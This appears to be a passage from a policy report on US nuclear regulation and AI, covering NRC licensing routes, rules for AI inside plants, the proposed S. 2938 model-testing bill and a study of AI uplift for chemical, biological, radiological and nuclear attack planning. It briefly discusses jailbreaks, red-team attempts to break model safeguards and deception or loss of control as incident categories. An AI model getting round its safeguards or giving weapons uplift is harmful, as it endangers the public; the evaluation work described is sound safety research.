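That is one accident in 4,000 years, a rate 250 times the first estimate and two and a half times the benchmark, even though none of the individual machines has become less reliable. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power and the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, so counting the generators would have overstated the plant's safety.

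Software can be a shared cause too. If one AI program schedules maintenance for both generators and the pump, a flaw in it could leave all three unfit at the same time. Risk analysts try to include shared causes, but they need data to estimate how likely those causes are. The industry has tested diesel generators for decades. It has no comparable record for AI programs in safety roles, and analysts may learn little about a program's next version from the record of the current one. An applicant could therefore give a precise probability for an AI failure without much evidence for it.

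### Parts 50, 52 and 53

Part 50's main weakness is that a company may spend billions on construction before it knows whether it will get an operating licence. In 1989 the NRC adopted Part 52 to settle more questions in advance. Under Part 52, a company can get a combined licence to build and operate a plant. Before loading fuel, it must show that the finished plant passes the tests and inspections listed in the licence.

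Part 52 also lets a reactor designer apply for design certification, under which the NRC approves a standard design without tying it to a site. A power company can later use the certified design without defending it from the beginning. Similarly, an early site permit approves a location in advance. A company that uses both can leave many questions out of its licence application.

The drawback is that a builder who finds that a certified detail doesn't work well on site may need the NRC's approval to change it. This happened during construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC acknowledges in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that some of the changes that needed approval there "may not have been important to safety".

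Part 53 took effect on April 29, 2026, after seven years of work. The older rules were developed around large water-cooled reactors and often prescribe specific methods, so companies with other designs have needed exemptions. Part 53 applies to any type of reactor. According to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026), an applicant can set high-level safety objectives and show how its design meets them, using risk measures suited to that design. The rule moves away from the traditional requirement that a reactor remain safe if any single component fails.

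| Route | What the company gets | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 50 | A construction permit, then an operating licence | Construction can begin before the design is final | The NRC could refuse the operating licence after the company has built the plant |
| Part 52 | A combined licence, often for a certified design at an approved site | The NRC settles most questions before construction | Changes during construction can need approval |
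| Part 53 | Either of the above, under risk-based rules | Suits new types of reactor and needs fewer exemptions | Depends more on the quality of the risk estimates |

For a new kind of reactor, Part 53 is probably the better approach, because rules written for water-cooled reactors do little for one cooled by molten salt. I am less confident that it is better for novel software. A fixed requirement for a separate, simple backup protects the plant even if engineers have badly misjudged how often the software fails, whereas a risk-based rule may let a company argue that it doesn't need the backup.

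### What two reviews took

NuScale, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, applied for design certification at the end of 2016. The NRC finished its technical review in August 2020 and issued the certification in January 2023, six years after the application. NuScale has said that it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing the application.

The certification did not bring NuScale a working plant. It covered a 50-megawatt reactor, but the company wanted to sell a 77-megawatt version, which needed a further approval that the NRC gave in May 2025. By then a group of western utilities had cancelled the first planned NuScale plant after its expected costs rose sharply. In November 2026 the company still had no signed order, according to Freedom Bunker's *Fast-Track For Nuclear Reactors* (2026).

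A more recent review was much faster. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, applied in May 2025 to build a small reactor near Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and received a construction permit about 16 months later, in September 2026. Freedom Bunker describes this as the first NRC permit for a small modular reactor, a type that companies plan to build largely from factory-made parts. TVA's board had approved $350 million for the project by 2024, which covers design and preparation as well as licensing.

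The two cases are weak evidence of whether the NRC has become faster, because the applications were so different. TVA already had an early site permit, which took more than three years to get, and it still needs an operating licence. NuScale was asking the NRC to approve a complete and unfamiliar design. Still, 16 months is quick by past standards. Renewals have sped up too. In 2026 the NRC took 12 months or less to review renewals for the Hatch and Robinson plants, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

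The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a longer review means higher fees as well as more delay. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress cut the hourly rate for advanced-reactor applicants by roughly half. But NuScale spent most of its half a billion dollars producing evidence, and lower fees do little to reduce that expense.

### Did licensing hold nuclear power back?

Permitting takes about 40% of the roughly ten years needed to plan and build a nuclear plant, according to a *Scientific American* estimate that Freedom Bunker cites. A company must pay its engineers for those four years without selling any electricity. Some of the work also added little to safety. When nobody had objected to a reactor, the mandatory hearing mostly repeated a review that the regulator's staff had already finished.

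Companies have not built many of the reactors that the NRC approved. The American Action Forum counts 20 applications under the 1989 rules, of which the NRC approved eight. Only Vogtle's two new reactors have reached commercial operation. Companies suspended or ended the other approved projects because of cost or for other reasons. The forum supports faster licensing, but its figures suggest that obstacles other than licensing stopped most of these projects.

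Vogtle's owners applied for a combined licence in 2008 and received it in 2012, but the reactors did not enter service until 2023 and 2024. The reactors cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Erik Cothron of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that favours licensing reform, calls financing the industry's biggest hurdle.

Regulation may have mattered more than these dates suggest, since strict quality rules and approvals for design changes can also slow construction. Loris (2026) told a Senate committee that outdated rules raise the price of nuclear power. That effect is hard to separate from the effects of poor planning, inexperienced suppliers and the difficulty of building any large project for the first time in decades.

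The safety record is just as hard to interpret. The only meltdown at a large US commercial plant happened at Three Mile Island in 1979, and it released little radioactivity. That reactor had received its operating licence only about a year earlier. Supporters of strict licensing can point to the decades since without another meltdown, though later improvements in training and inspection deserve some of the credit. Licensing probably does make plants safer, because it forces companies to find design faults while they are still cheap to fix, but we can't tell from the record how much of the process is necessary.

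### The overhaul since 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. By July 2026, at least 21 of the agency's 67 active rulemakings were tied to the order, according to a Breakthrough Institute count cited in Power Magazine's *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal*.

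The largest is a 553-page proposal that the NRC published on July 1, 2026. It was not yet final in early December. NRC officials expected to finish it around the end of the year, and they estimate that it could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The main changes would:

- let companies build parts of a plant that don't affect safety before they have a permit;
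- extend licence renewals from 20 years to 40;
- allow applicants to propose risk-based alternatives to many fixed requirements;
- focus safety analysis on "credible, realistic risks";
- offer a new set of quality rules, under which the NRC could stop overseeing some suppliers.

The last two could matter for AI. Someone has to decide which risks are credible, and an AI failure that has never happened in a plant may look less credible than a broken pipe because nobody has data on it. Less oversight of suppliers would also leave the NRC with even less influence over unlicensed AI firms. The effect depends on how the NRC uses its discretion, because it would still have to find reasonable assurance of adequate protection before issuing a licence.

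The agency also has fewer experienced people to do this work. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. By contrast, the December permitting law allows higher pay for NRC staff, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*. A deadline is reasonable if the agency has enough experts to meet it, but with too few, reviewers may have to accept an applicant's risk estimates without checking them properly.

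The same law lets companies start building uranium enrichment plants while the NRC is still considering their licences. Freedom Bunker notes that developers would be risking their own money. But the NRC may find it harder to refuse a licence once a plant is half built, and enrichment can produce material for a bomb.

### Reactors that the NRC does not license

The Energy and Defense Departments can authorise certain reactors of their own without an NRC licence, and use of this route is growing. In August 2026 the Army's Janus programme awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and run very small reactors at military bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

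A company that wants to sell the same design commercially still needs an NRC licence. Under a rule the NRC finalised in October 2026, it can cite a department's authorisation as evidence that the design performs its safety functions. It must explain how that evidence meets NRC requirements and address anything that has changed, such as the site, the hazards or the design.

Under Executive Order 14300, the NRC should look only at new risks, not those that the departments have already addressed. The Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics fear that this could bypass independent civilian review. They point out that some military data may be classified and that the departments may accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that nothing in the rule lets it "forego an independent review" and added a passage to the final version confirming that its safety standards have not changed.

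NRC staff can also get involved earlier. Guidance the agency released in January 2026 lets them observe the departments' reviews, ask questions and offer comments (Camacho, 2026, *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*). The December permitting law should help outsiders too, because it requires the Energy Department to publish more about how it authorises nuclear facilities.

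Reusing good test data makes sense, and a year of safe reactor operation is better evidence than a computer model, but it is less useful if conditions change. Suppose an Army reactor used AI to run with very few operators, and its maker then proposed the same system for a data centre near a city. A year of steady operation on a remote base would provide little evidence of how the AI would respond to faults that had not occurred there, and the NRC would need to test those responses separately.

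## Do existing reactor licences cover AI installed in a plant?

Existing licences do cover AI, because the owner of a licensed plant is responsible for everything in it, including the software. But the NRC has no separate licence for AI and no regulation specific to it. It regulates equipment by what the equipment does, so a program that moves a valve has to meet the same rules whether it uses machine learning or fixed logic. Owners can install some kinds of AI without asking the NRC first. For the kinds that do need approval, its staff think they need more guidance on how to judge them.

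### How plants use AI now

So far, the nuclear industry has mostly used AI for work far removed from running the reactor. In *NRC and Artificial Intelligence*, Hall and Bales (2025) told state officials in June 2025 that many of the industry's uses were in activities the NRC does not regulate, with regulated uses "coming soon".

The best-known example is at Diablo Canyon in California. In November 2024 the plant's owner, PG&E, announced that it was installing Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI tool made by the start-up Atomic Canyon. The tool helps workers search technical documents and regulatory records and does not control any plant equipment.

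Other uses are closer to the reactor. Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion article by the communications analyst Steve Saunders, reports that Constellation Energy uses AI at two reactors to predict maintenance needs, plan fuel use and monitor core temperatures. Saunders counts four US reactors with AI in live use, including Diablo Canyon and a research reactor at Purdue University.

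The true number is probably higher, though it depends on what counts as AI. The agendas for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* list a 2025 talk by Duke Energy on using AI to prepare licence renewals. Westinghouse spoke that year about using AI for visual inspections and for choosing how to arrange fuel in a core. Exelon, whose nuclear plants now belong to Constellation, had already presented work on automating its fault records in 2021.

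### Safety-related equipment

The rules for a new system depend first on whether it is "safety-related". US regulations use this term for equipment that must work during and after an accident to keep the reactor's cooling system intact, shut the reactor down, or prevent a serious release of radiation. The reactor protection system, which automatically shuts the reactor down if a reading passes a set limit, is safety-related, but a program that drafts work schedules is not.

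Safety-related equipment must meet Appendix B to Part 50, a set of quality assurance rules dating from 1970. Its 18 criteria cover matters such as design, purchasing, testing and fixing faults. Software must also meet engineering standards, such as IEEE 7-4.3.2 for computers in safety systems. In practice, the developer writes down everything the program must do, and independent engineers trace each requirement to a piece of the design and to a test. This is hard with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data and engineers can't point to the part that meets a particular requirement.

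The NRC's July 2026 proposal includes optional quality rules whose strictness would depend on an item's importance to safety and risk, according to Power Magazine. That makes the initial classification more important, and AI is easy to classify wrongly. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators, gives the example of an AI system that makes a plant less safe without being connected to any safety-related equipment. The system analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, and some of these shutdowns also trip the reactor, which puts extra demand on the safety systems.

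That paper sets out shared principles and has no legal force. It sorts AI systems by how much a failure could affect safety and by how independently the AI acts. The most worrying case is when a failure could be serious and there is too little time for anyone to check the AI's output. Then either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage.

### The cybersecurity rule

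Under 10 CFR 73.54, a 2009 rule, the owner must protect against cyberattack the computers and networks that serve safety, security or emergency functions, as well as supporting systems whose failure could harm those functions. The NRC approves each plant's cybersecurity plan, and the owner has to assess any change to a protected system before making it.

Plants commonly use one-way connections that let data leave the control systems but not enter them. An AI program on the office network can therefore read plant data but cannot send commands. A program that adjusts equipment has to run inside the protected network, where the owner can't simply connect it to a cloud service or accept automatic updates from the supplier. These restrictions are a strong safeguard against attackers, but they don't prevent the model from giving wrong answers.

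The rule may soon become more flexible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would let applicants for new plants choose a newer rule that scales protection to the consequences of an attack. The agency also wants to cut about 19% of the security controls in its main guide to 73.54, because it says they concern general computer hygiene more than safety. It would also drop a separate duty to report cyber events, under which no plant has ever made a report. Owners would report these events through the ordinary channels for safety and security events.

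### Changes that need no approval

Owners modify their plants constantly, and the NRC could not approve every new motor or cable. The rule that decides which changes it must see is 10 CFR 50.59. The owner's engineers first check whether a change affects anything described in the plant's final safety analysis report. If it might do harm there, they evaluate it against eight criteria. The owner needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

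- make an accident, or a malfunction of equipment important to safety, more than minimally more likely;
- make the consequences of either more than minimally worse;
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result from those already analysed;
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material;
- replace a calculation method described in the safety report with a different one.

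The owner also needs an amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications, which are the operating limits in the licence. Otherwise, the owner can go ahead, keeps a record of its reasoning and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. The agency may therefore first hear of an AI system long after it was switched on.

AI is also entering this review process. At the NRC's September 2025 workshop, the AI supplier Nuclearn gave a talk on how AI is transforming 50.59 work. Engineers still have to sign the result, but if they rely on a program that wrongly screens out a risky change, the NRC may not examine it before the owner makes it.

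### One system in three stages

A plant's owner might start with an AI tool that searches maintenance records, later let it advise operators, and finally let it adjust a control system.

| What the AI does | Main rules | Does the NRC have to approve it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches maintenance records | Quality rules for any safety work that uses the results | No |
| Advises control room operators | 50.59, and 73.54 if it supports a protected function | Only if it changes the technical specifications or fails the 50.59 test |
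| Adjusts a control system | 50.59 and 73.54, plus safety software standards if the system is safety-related | Probably, and almost certainly for the reactor protection system |

When a cooling pump vibrates, an engineer might use an AI tool to search plant records for earlier cases. The tool changes neither the plant nor any procedure in the safety report, so the owner can install it without approval. If the engineer uses an old record to decide whether a safety-related pump is fit for service, the quality rules apply to that decision, and the engineer has to check the record itself. This check will catch an invented record but not a relevant one that the tool failed to find.

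Owners currently have to store safeguards information, such as details of a plant's defences, on standalone computers, so it is off limits to a networked tool. The June proposal would let staff view this information from networked computers through a controlled connection.

**Advising operators.** The tool now monitors the pump's sensors and recommends when to switch to a backup. If operators keep their existing instruments and procedures, the owner could probably install it after its own 50.59 review. The owner would need approval to replace a test required by the technical specifications with the AI's monitoring. It would also need an exemption to use the AI as a reason to employ fewer licensed operators than the regulations require.

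The weak point is how operators behave once the tool is in use. They trust their instruments because they can learn the logic behind them and can usually see when one has failed. The three regulators warn that operators using an AI system may ignore good advice or stop checking what the system recommends. If they accept every recommendation within seconds, the AI is effectively in control, even though the owner reviewed it as an adviser.

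**Adjusting a control system.** Finally, the tool adjusts the feedwater valves, which regulate the water that carries heat away from the reactor. Plants already automate this with conventional controllers, which usually fail in a few known ways, such as leaving a valve open, shut or stuck, and the safety report covers those failures. An AI controller might move several valves in a combination nobody has analysed. That would be a malfunction with a different result, so the owner would need a licence amendment. The owner might avoid this by adding a simple, non-AI device that keeps the valves within the range already analysed. The three regulators recommend this kind of limit.

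The owner would also have to show that accidents had not become more than minimally more likely. The industry's guide to 50.59 generally treats an increase of up to 10% in an accident's frequency as minimal. Suppose the plant loses feedwater once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The AI must not raise this above 0.11. The statistical uncertainty in a count of *n* events is about √*n*, so engineers would need about 400 events to measure the rate to within 5% and reliably detect a 10% rise:

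400 ÷ 0.1 = 4,000 reactor-years

The 94 US reactors would need more than 40 years to accumulate that much experience. Engineers face the same problem with ordinary equipment, so they mostly rely on judgement about how it can fail. It is harder to judge how AI can fail.

Part of the NRC's July 2026 proposal would let owners use the results of probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change brings no more than a minimal increase in risk. This provision is poorly suited to AI. The NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component.

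### The search for gaps

In June 2023 the NRC began a comprehensive check of whether its rules could handle AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a contractor, did the analysis, and the NRC published the report in October 2024. The analysts started with more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations and often contain more detail than the regulations themselves. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they asked three questions about each:

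- Could AI be used within the guide's scope?
- Is the guide flexible enough to allow it?
- Does the guide give enough help in evaluating it?

They found potential gaps in 71 guides, or about one in seven, and then checked the regulations for conflicts in the same areas. The gaps fell into eight categories:

| Category | Typical problem |
|---|---|
| Periodic testing and monitoring (the largest category) | The guide assumes that people do the tests |
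| Other manual actions | The guide implies a human operator or technician |
| Special computations | Too little guidance on evaluating results from AI |
| Testing before start-up | AI may need extra tests |
| Control room conditions | The guide protects people, who might not be there if AI ran the plant |
| Safety software | The guide is adequate but may need a supplement |
| Radiation safety | The guide reserves tasks for certified professionals |
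| Training and human factors | It is unclear what operators should learn if AI does part of their job |

The regulations themselves had fewer problems. Most require an action to be completed without specifying that a human must do it, and most don't prescribe a method of calculation. The exceptions include the rules on modelling emergency core cooling and metal fracture, which call for physics-based methods, so a machine-learning model trained only on past data would not qualify.

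The NRC concluded that its framework was "generally sufficient". The finding is credible within its scope because it rests on a systematic reading of the rules. But the analysts were testing whether the rules can accommodate AI, not whether a reviewer could use them to tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one. Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who leads this work, made a similar distinction in Nextgov's February 2025 article *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*. He called the regulations fairly flexible but said matters get "more nuanced" when someone has to verify that an AI system is explainable.

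### Guidance since 2024

The contractor recommended new guidance on four subjects: the quality of training data, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and evidence for AI calculations. It also suggested studying other agencies' work and running a pilot. An NRC working group took up these ideas, and by September 2025 it had compared nine options.

Dennis (2025) reports in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that the group preferred five forms of new guidance, from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide covering all uses of AI. The options it found less desirable included writing a new regulation and leaving everything as it was. The group observed that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether an application is complete. So the NRC's own specialists do not take "generally sufficient" to mean that no further work is needed.

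The NRC has also worked with Argonne and Sandia national laboratories to prepare and evaluate a mock application for a machine-learning safety system that monitors the condition of equipment (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025, *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*). The team discussed a draft report at an NRC symposium in March 2026. The exercise should expose missing evidence before a real plant depends on such a review.

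At the NRC's September 2026 workshop, its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said the agency needed to understand what a licensee's AI does and "how it could fail". She also said the agency was evaluating where its regulatory approach may need to change, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. A new AI strategy was due within months. In November the NRC still described the framework as generally sufficient and said it might update its guidance.

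### Does AI need rules of its own?

Saunders thinks the NRC has made a basic mistake by treating AI as ordinary software. In a later article for Fierce Network, he argues that AI learns, changes and fails differently from conventional programs, so safety-critical AI needs its own regulation. He welcomes the agency's recent research as a sign that it is starting to agree.

His description of a regulatory void is too strong. The quality, cybersecurity and change-control rules already apply to AI, and an owner that ignored them would breach its licence conditions. His outside experts also disagree. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told him that AI in nuclear plants was not a concern, while a former head of Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory called that attitude dangerous, but neither pointed to a specific failure.

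The NRC largely agrees with him on the technical question, though. In principles it signed in 2024, it accepted that AI systems can fail in unexpected ways, that testing alone can't give significant assurance of their safety, and that their performance can decline as plant conditions move away from the training data. It also accepted that existing standards do not provide enough assurance where a failure would have severe consequences.

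Much of the remaining dispute depends on whether the AI keeps learning after installation. If the owner freezes the model, engineers can review each retrained version under 50.59 as a separate change, like any other software update. If the model learns continuously, the version in the plant might soon differ from the one the engineers assessed, and the existing process can't handle that well. The simplest answer is to forbid continuous learning in any system that could seriously affect safety.

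A frozen model can still become unreliable as pumps wear and sensors age, so the owner also needs to monitor its accuracy and have a working alternative ready. The current rules let the NRC require both, but they don't say how much monitoring is enough.

### What needs a statute

Most of this needs only guidance. NRC staff could explain what training data an applicant must supply, how to test for rare events, and when retraining counts as a change under 50.59. Guidance is quick to revise, which suits a technology that changes every few months. More than two years have passed since the gap assessment, so Congress could help by setting a deadline.

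Owners may also want permission to retrain a model within agreed limits without repeating the whole review. In 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration explicit power to approve plans for this kind of change to medical devices. The NRC can probably do the same through licence conditions, because the Atomic Energy Act gives it wide discretion over what a licence contains.

A binding ban on continuous learning in safety systems would require a regulation, which the NRC already has the power to write. A statute makes sense if Congress wants a protection that a future commission cannot waive. The best candidate is a requirement that every large reactor keep a way to shut down that doesn't depend on AI. Existing plants already have one, so the requirement would cost them little, and it would stay useful however good the AI became.

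The clearest gap in the law concerns suppliers. Under the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, companies that supply safety-related components must tell the NRC about defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. That duty usually won't cover a program that only advises operators. If the maker of such a program found a flaw in a model used at ten plants, it might have no legal obligation to tell the NRC, and each owner would have to find the problem itself. The NRC can't close this gap with guidance, but Congress could by extending the duty to AI that influences how operators run a reactor.

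## Could AI models be licensed for nuclear risk before release?

Congress could probably require AI developers to get a licence before they release a powerful model, but no federal law does so now. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill that comes closest, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would make Energy Department testing compulsory, but a model would not have to pass. Since June 2026, even without a new law, the Trump administration has influenced when companies release their strongest models.

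### What S. 2938 would require

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Engineers estimate this number by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values that make up a model) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would fall just over the line:

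6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released openly in December 2024, took only about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, a thirtieth of the threshold. Developers also keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below it. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

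Each developer above the threshold would have to join a testing programme. If the Secretary asked, it would have to hand over the model's code, training data, weights (the parameters, which let anyone who has them run the model) and details of its design and training. A developer that refused could not give anyone outside the company access to the model, whether by selling a service or by publishing the weights. The fine would be at least $1 million a day.

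The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term that covers loss of human control, threats to critical infrastructure, deception by the model and "weaponization" by a US adversary. They would try to break the model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those real attackers use, then give the developer a formal report.

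The bill does not mention nuclear weapons, but tests for nuclear risk would come under weaponisation. NNSA, which already tests some models by agreement, would be the natural body to run them. The bill also provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes.

The bill's sponsors propose collecting evidence before designing a licence. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The Secretary would update this plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

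By June 2026 the bill had not moved beyond referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 2938*. In September the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and someone would have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

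### How it differs from a reactor licence

Under the bill, a developer that hands over everything the department requests may release its model without waiting for the testers' report. It may do so even if the testers conclude that the model would help someone build a weapon. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met safety criteria, but the bill contains no such criteria.

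| | Reactor licence | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company has to show | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | That it joined the programme and supplied what officials requested |
| Who gives permission | The NRC | Nobody; a developer that complies may release |
| Can bad results stop the project? | Yes | No |
| Conditions after approval | Detailed operating limits and inspections | A continuing duty to supply information |
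| How the company can lose permission | The NRC can suspend or revoke the licence | Only by failing to comply |
| Role for the public | Can object and request a hearing | None |

This makes the bill closer to compulsory registration than to licensing. Officials would still gain some informal power, because they could keep requesting material they considered necessary, and a developer that released its model during a dispute over those requests would risk the daily fine. Chemical Facility Security News calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme and expects it to grow into active regulation. That is plausible, since the Energy Department would have to propose licensing rules within a year.

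### What would a licence certify?

To turn S. 2938 into a licensing law, Congress would need a standard that a model could fail. A better standard than banning models from giving any useful nuclear information is what researchers call uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other public tools. The ban would be unworkable because physics textbooks also contain useful nuclear information.

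One of the largest attempts to measure uplift comes from researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people with little expertise write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used only the internet, and another had an unreleased AI model from the start. A third group wrote a plan with the internet on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones were written with the model.

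The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale. The model also had to help people both write new plans and improve existing ones. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

The experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 26% of the nuclear cases they graded, but good instructions alone did not count as uplift, and the nuclear plans written with the model were not materially better than those written with the internet. In the nuclear exercise, a smuggler with $75,000 had to obtain nuclear material and take it across a border. The participants did not design a weapon, so the result is almost no evidence of whether the model could help someone design one. They were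 also novices, with no more than two courses in nuclear science, so the study doesn't show what a trained physicist could do with the same model.

Another difficulty is the burden of proof. Gupta and colleagues looked for evidence of uplift, whereas a reactor applicant has to supply evidence of safety. Suppose people with a model score 4 points higher on a 100-point scale than people without it, and the standard error is 4 points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly:

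4 ± 1.96 × 4 = −4 to 12 points

This range includes zero, so the testers would report no significant uplift. It also includes 10 points, so a developer that had to prove the uplift was below 10 would fail. If the average difference stayed the same, the developer would need about 70% more participants to pass. Many models will probably produce unclear results, so Congress would have to decide whether such results allow or block a release.

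The regulator would also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. If a model stays on the developer's computers, its safeguards are part of the product. But Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that probably no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks (methods of getting around its safeguards). A licence could require that jailbreaks take a lot of work to find and that the developer detect their use quickly, but the regulator could not certify that nobody will ever get around the safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so testers should judge it without them.

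### Existing controls on material and knowledge

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites worldwide, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. Producing that much usually takes large facilities that other countries can detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that a weapon's final assembly can happen in a small laboratory, so governments have long concentrated on watching for the production of material.

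Under the US Atomic Energy Act, a company needs a licence to hold plutonium or enriched uranium. For dangerous quantities, it also needs guards, alarms and precise records of where the material is.

Under 10 CFR Part 810, an Energy Department regulation, Americans need authorisation to help foreign nuclear programmes in ways that could contribute to the production of nuclear material. This includes providing technical data and advice as well as equipment. Much routine cooperation with friendly countries has a general authorisation, but sharing enrichment and reprocessing technology needs the Energy Secretary's specific approval. The regulation exempts publicly available information, so it probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that explains published research on centrifuges. It might apply if a company trained a model on a reactor supplier's confidential designs and let foreign customers use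 it.

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, or using these materials to generate energy, except data the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

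An AI model could produce Restricted Data that nobody had leaked to it. Most of the developer's staff would have no security clearance and no way to check whether the output was right. The main criminal penalties depend on what a person intended or had reason to believe, so prosecutors would struggle to convict a company that didn't know what its model could produce. The limits of the law are also unsettled. In 1979 the government won a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

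### What would a model licence add?

Existing law controls nuclear material well, and it controls secrets held by people who know they have them. It does not require anyone to check what a model can do before it is released. How much this gap matters depends on the type of weapon and who is seeking it.

Terrorists would still need nuclear material to build a weapon, so licensing AI models would matter mainly if a group had already stolen or bought some. A group is unlikely to have both the material and useful help from a model, but the damage would be so great that compulsory tests could be worth their modest cost.

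A government has more use for knowledge, because it can produce its own material. Allison and Herzog warn that AI could guide decisions about centrifuges and reprocessing, and replace some of the practical experience that new weapons programmes lack. They model the contest as the difference between a government's ability to hide its programme, *P*, and other countries' ability to detect it, *D*:

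relative advantage = *P* − *D*

Allison and Herzog set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, which gives −30, a clear lead for the detectors. Commercial progress in AI then makes *P* grow quickly before it levels off, while *D* rises in occasional steps, usually after a crisis. The numbers are illustrative, so the model can't predict whether or when hiding will become easier than detecting. They also cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who doubts that weapons programmes will absorb new technology easily. But their argument does show that knowledge and material are not fully separate obstacles, since better knowledge could help a government make material secretly. A US licence would still only delay a government that can use a foreign model or train its own.

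Licensing AI models could help most against radiological weapons, because radioactive sources are less tightly controlled than bomb material. Users of radioactive sources need a licence, and holders of the most dangerous ones must check staff backgrounds and restrict access. But in 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that its investigators had used forged licences to buy radioactive material from US suppliers. Radiological weapons are also where Gupta and colleagues found that an AI model made a material difference.

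| Attacker and weapon | Main obstacle | What a model licence would add |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists, nuclear weapon | Obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Little, unless they already have the material |
| Government, nuclear weapon | Producing the material undetected | Some delay, if US models are well ahead of the alternatives |
| Individual or group, radiological device | Obtaining and handling a strong source | The most, because sources are easier to get and tests have found uplift |

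### The licensing system of 2026

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may consult the government on who those partners should be.

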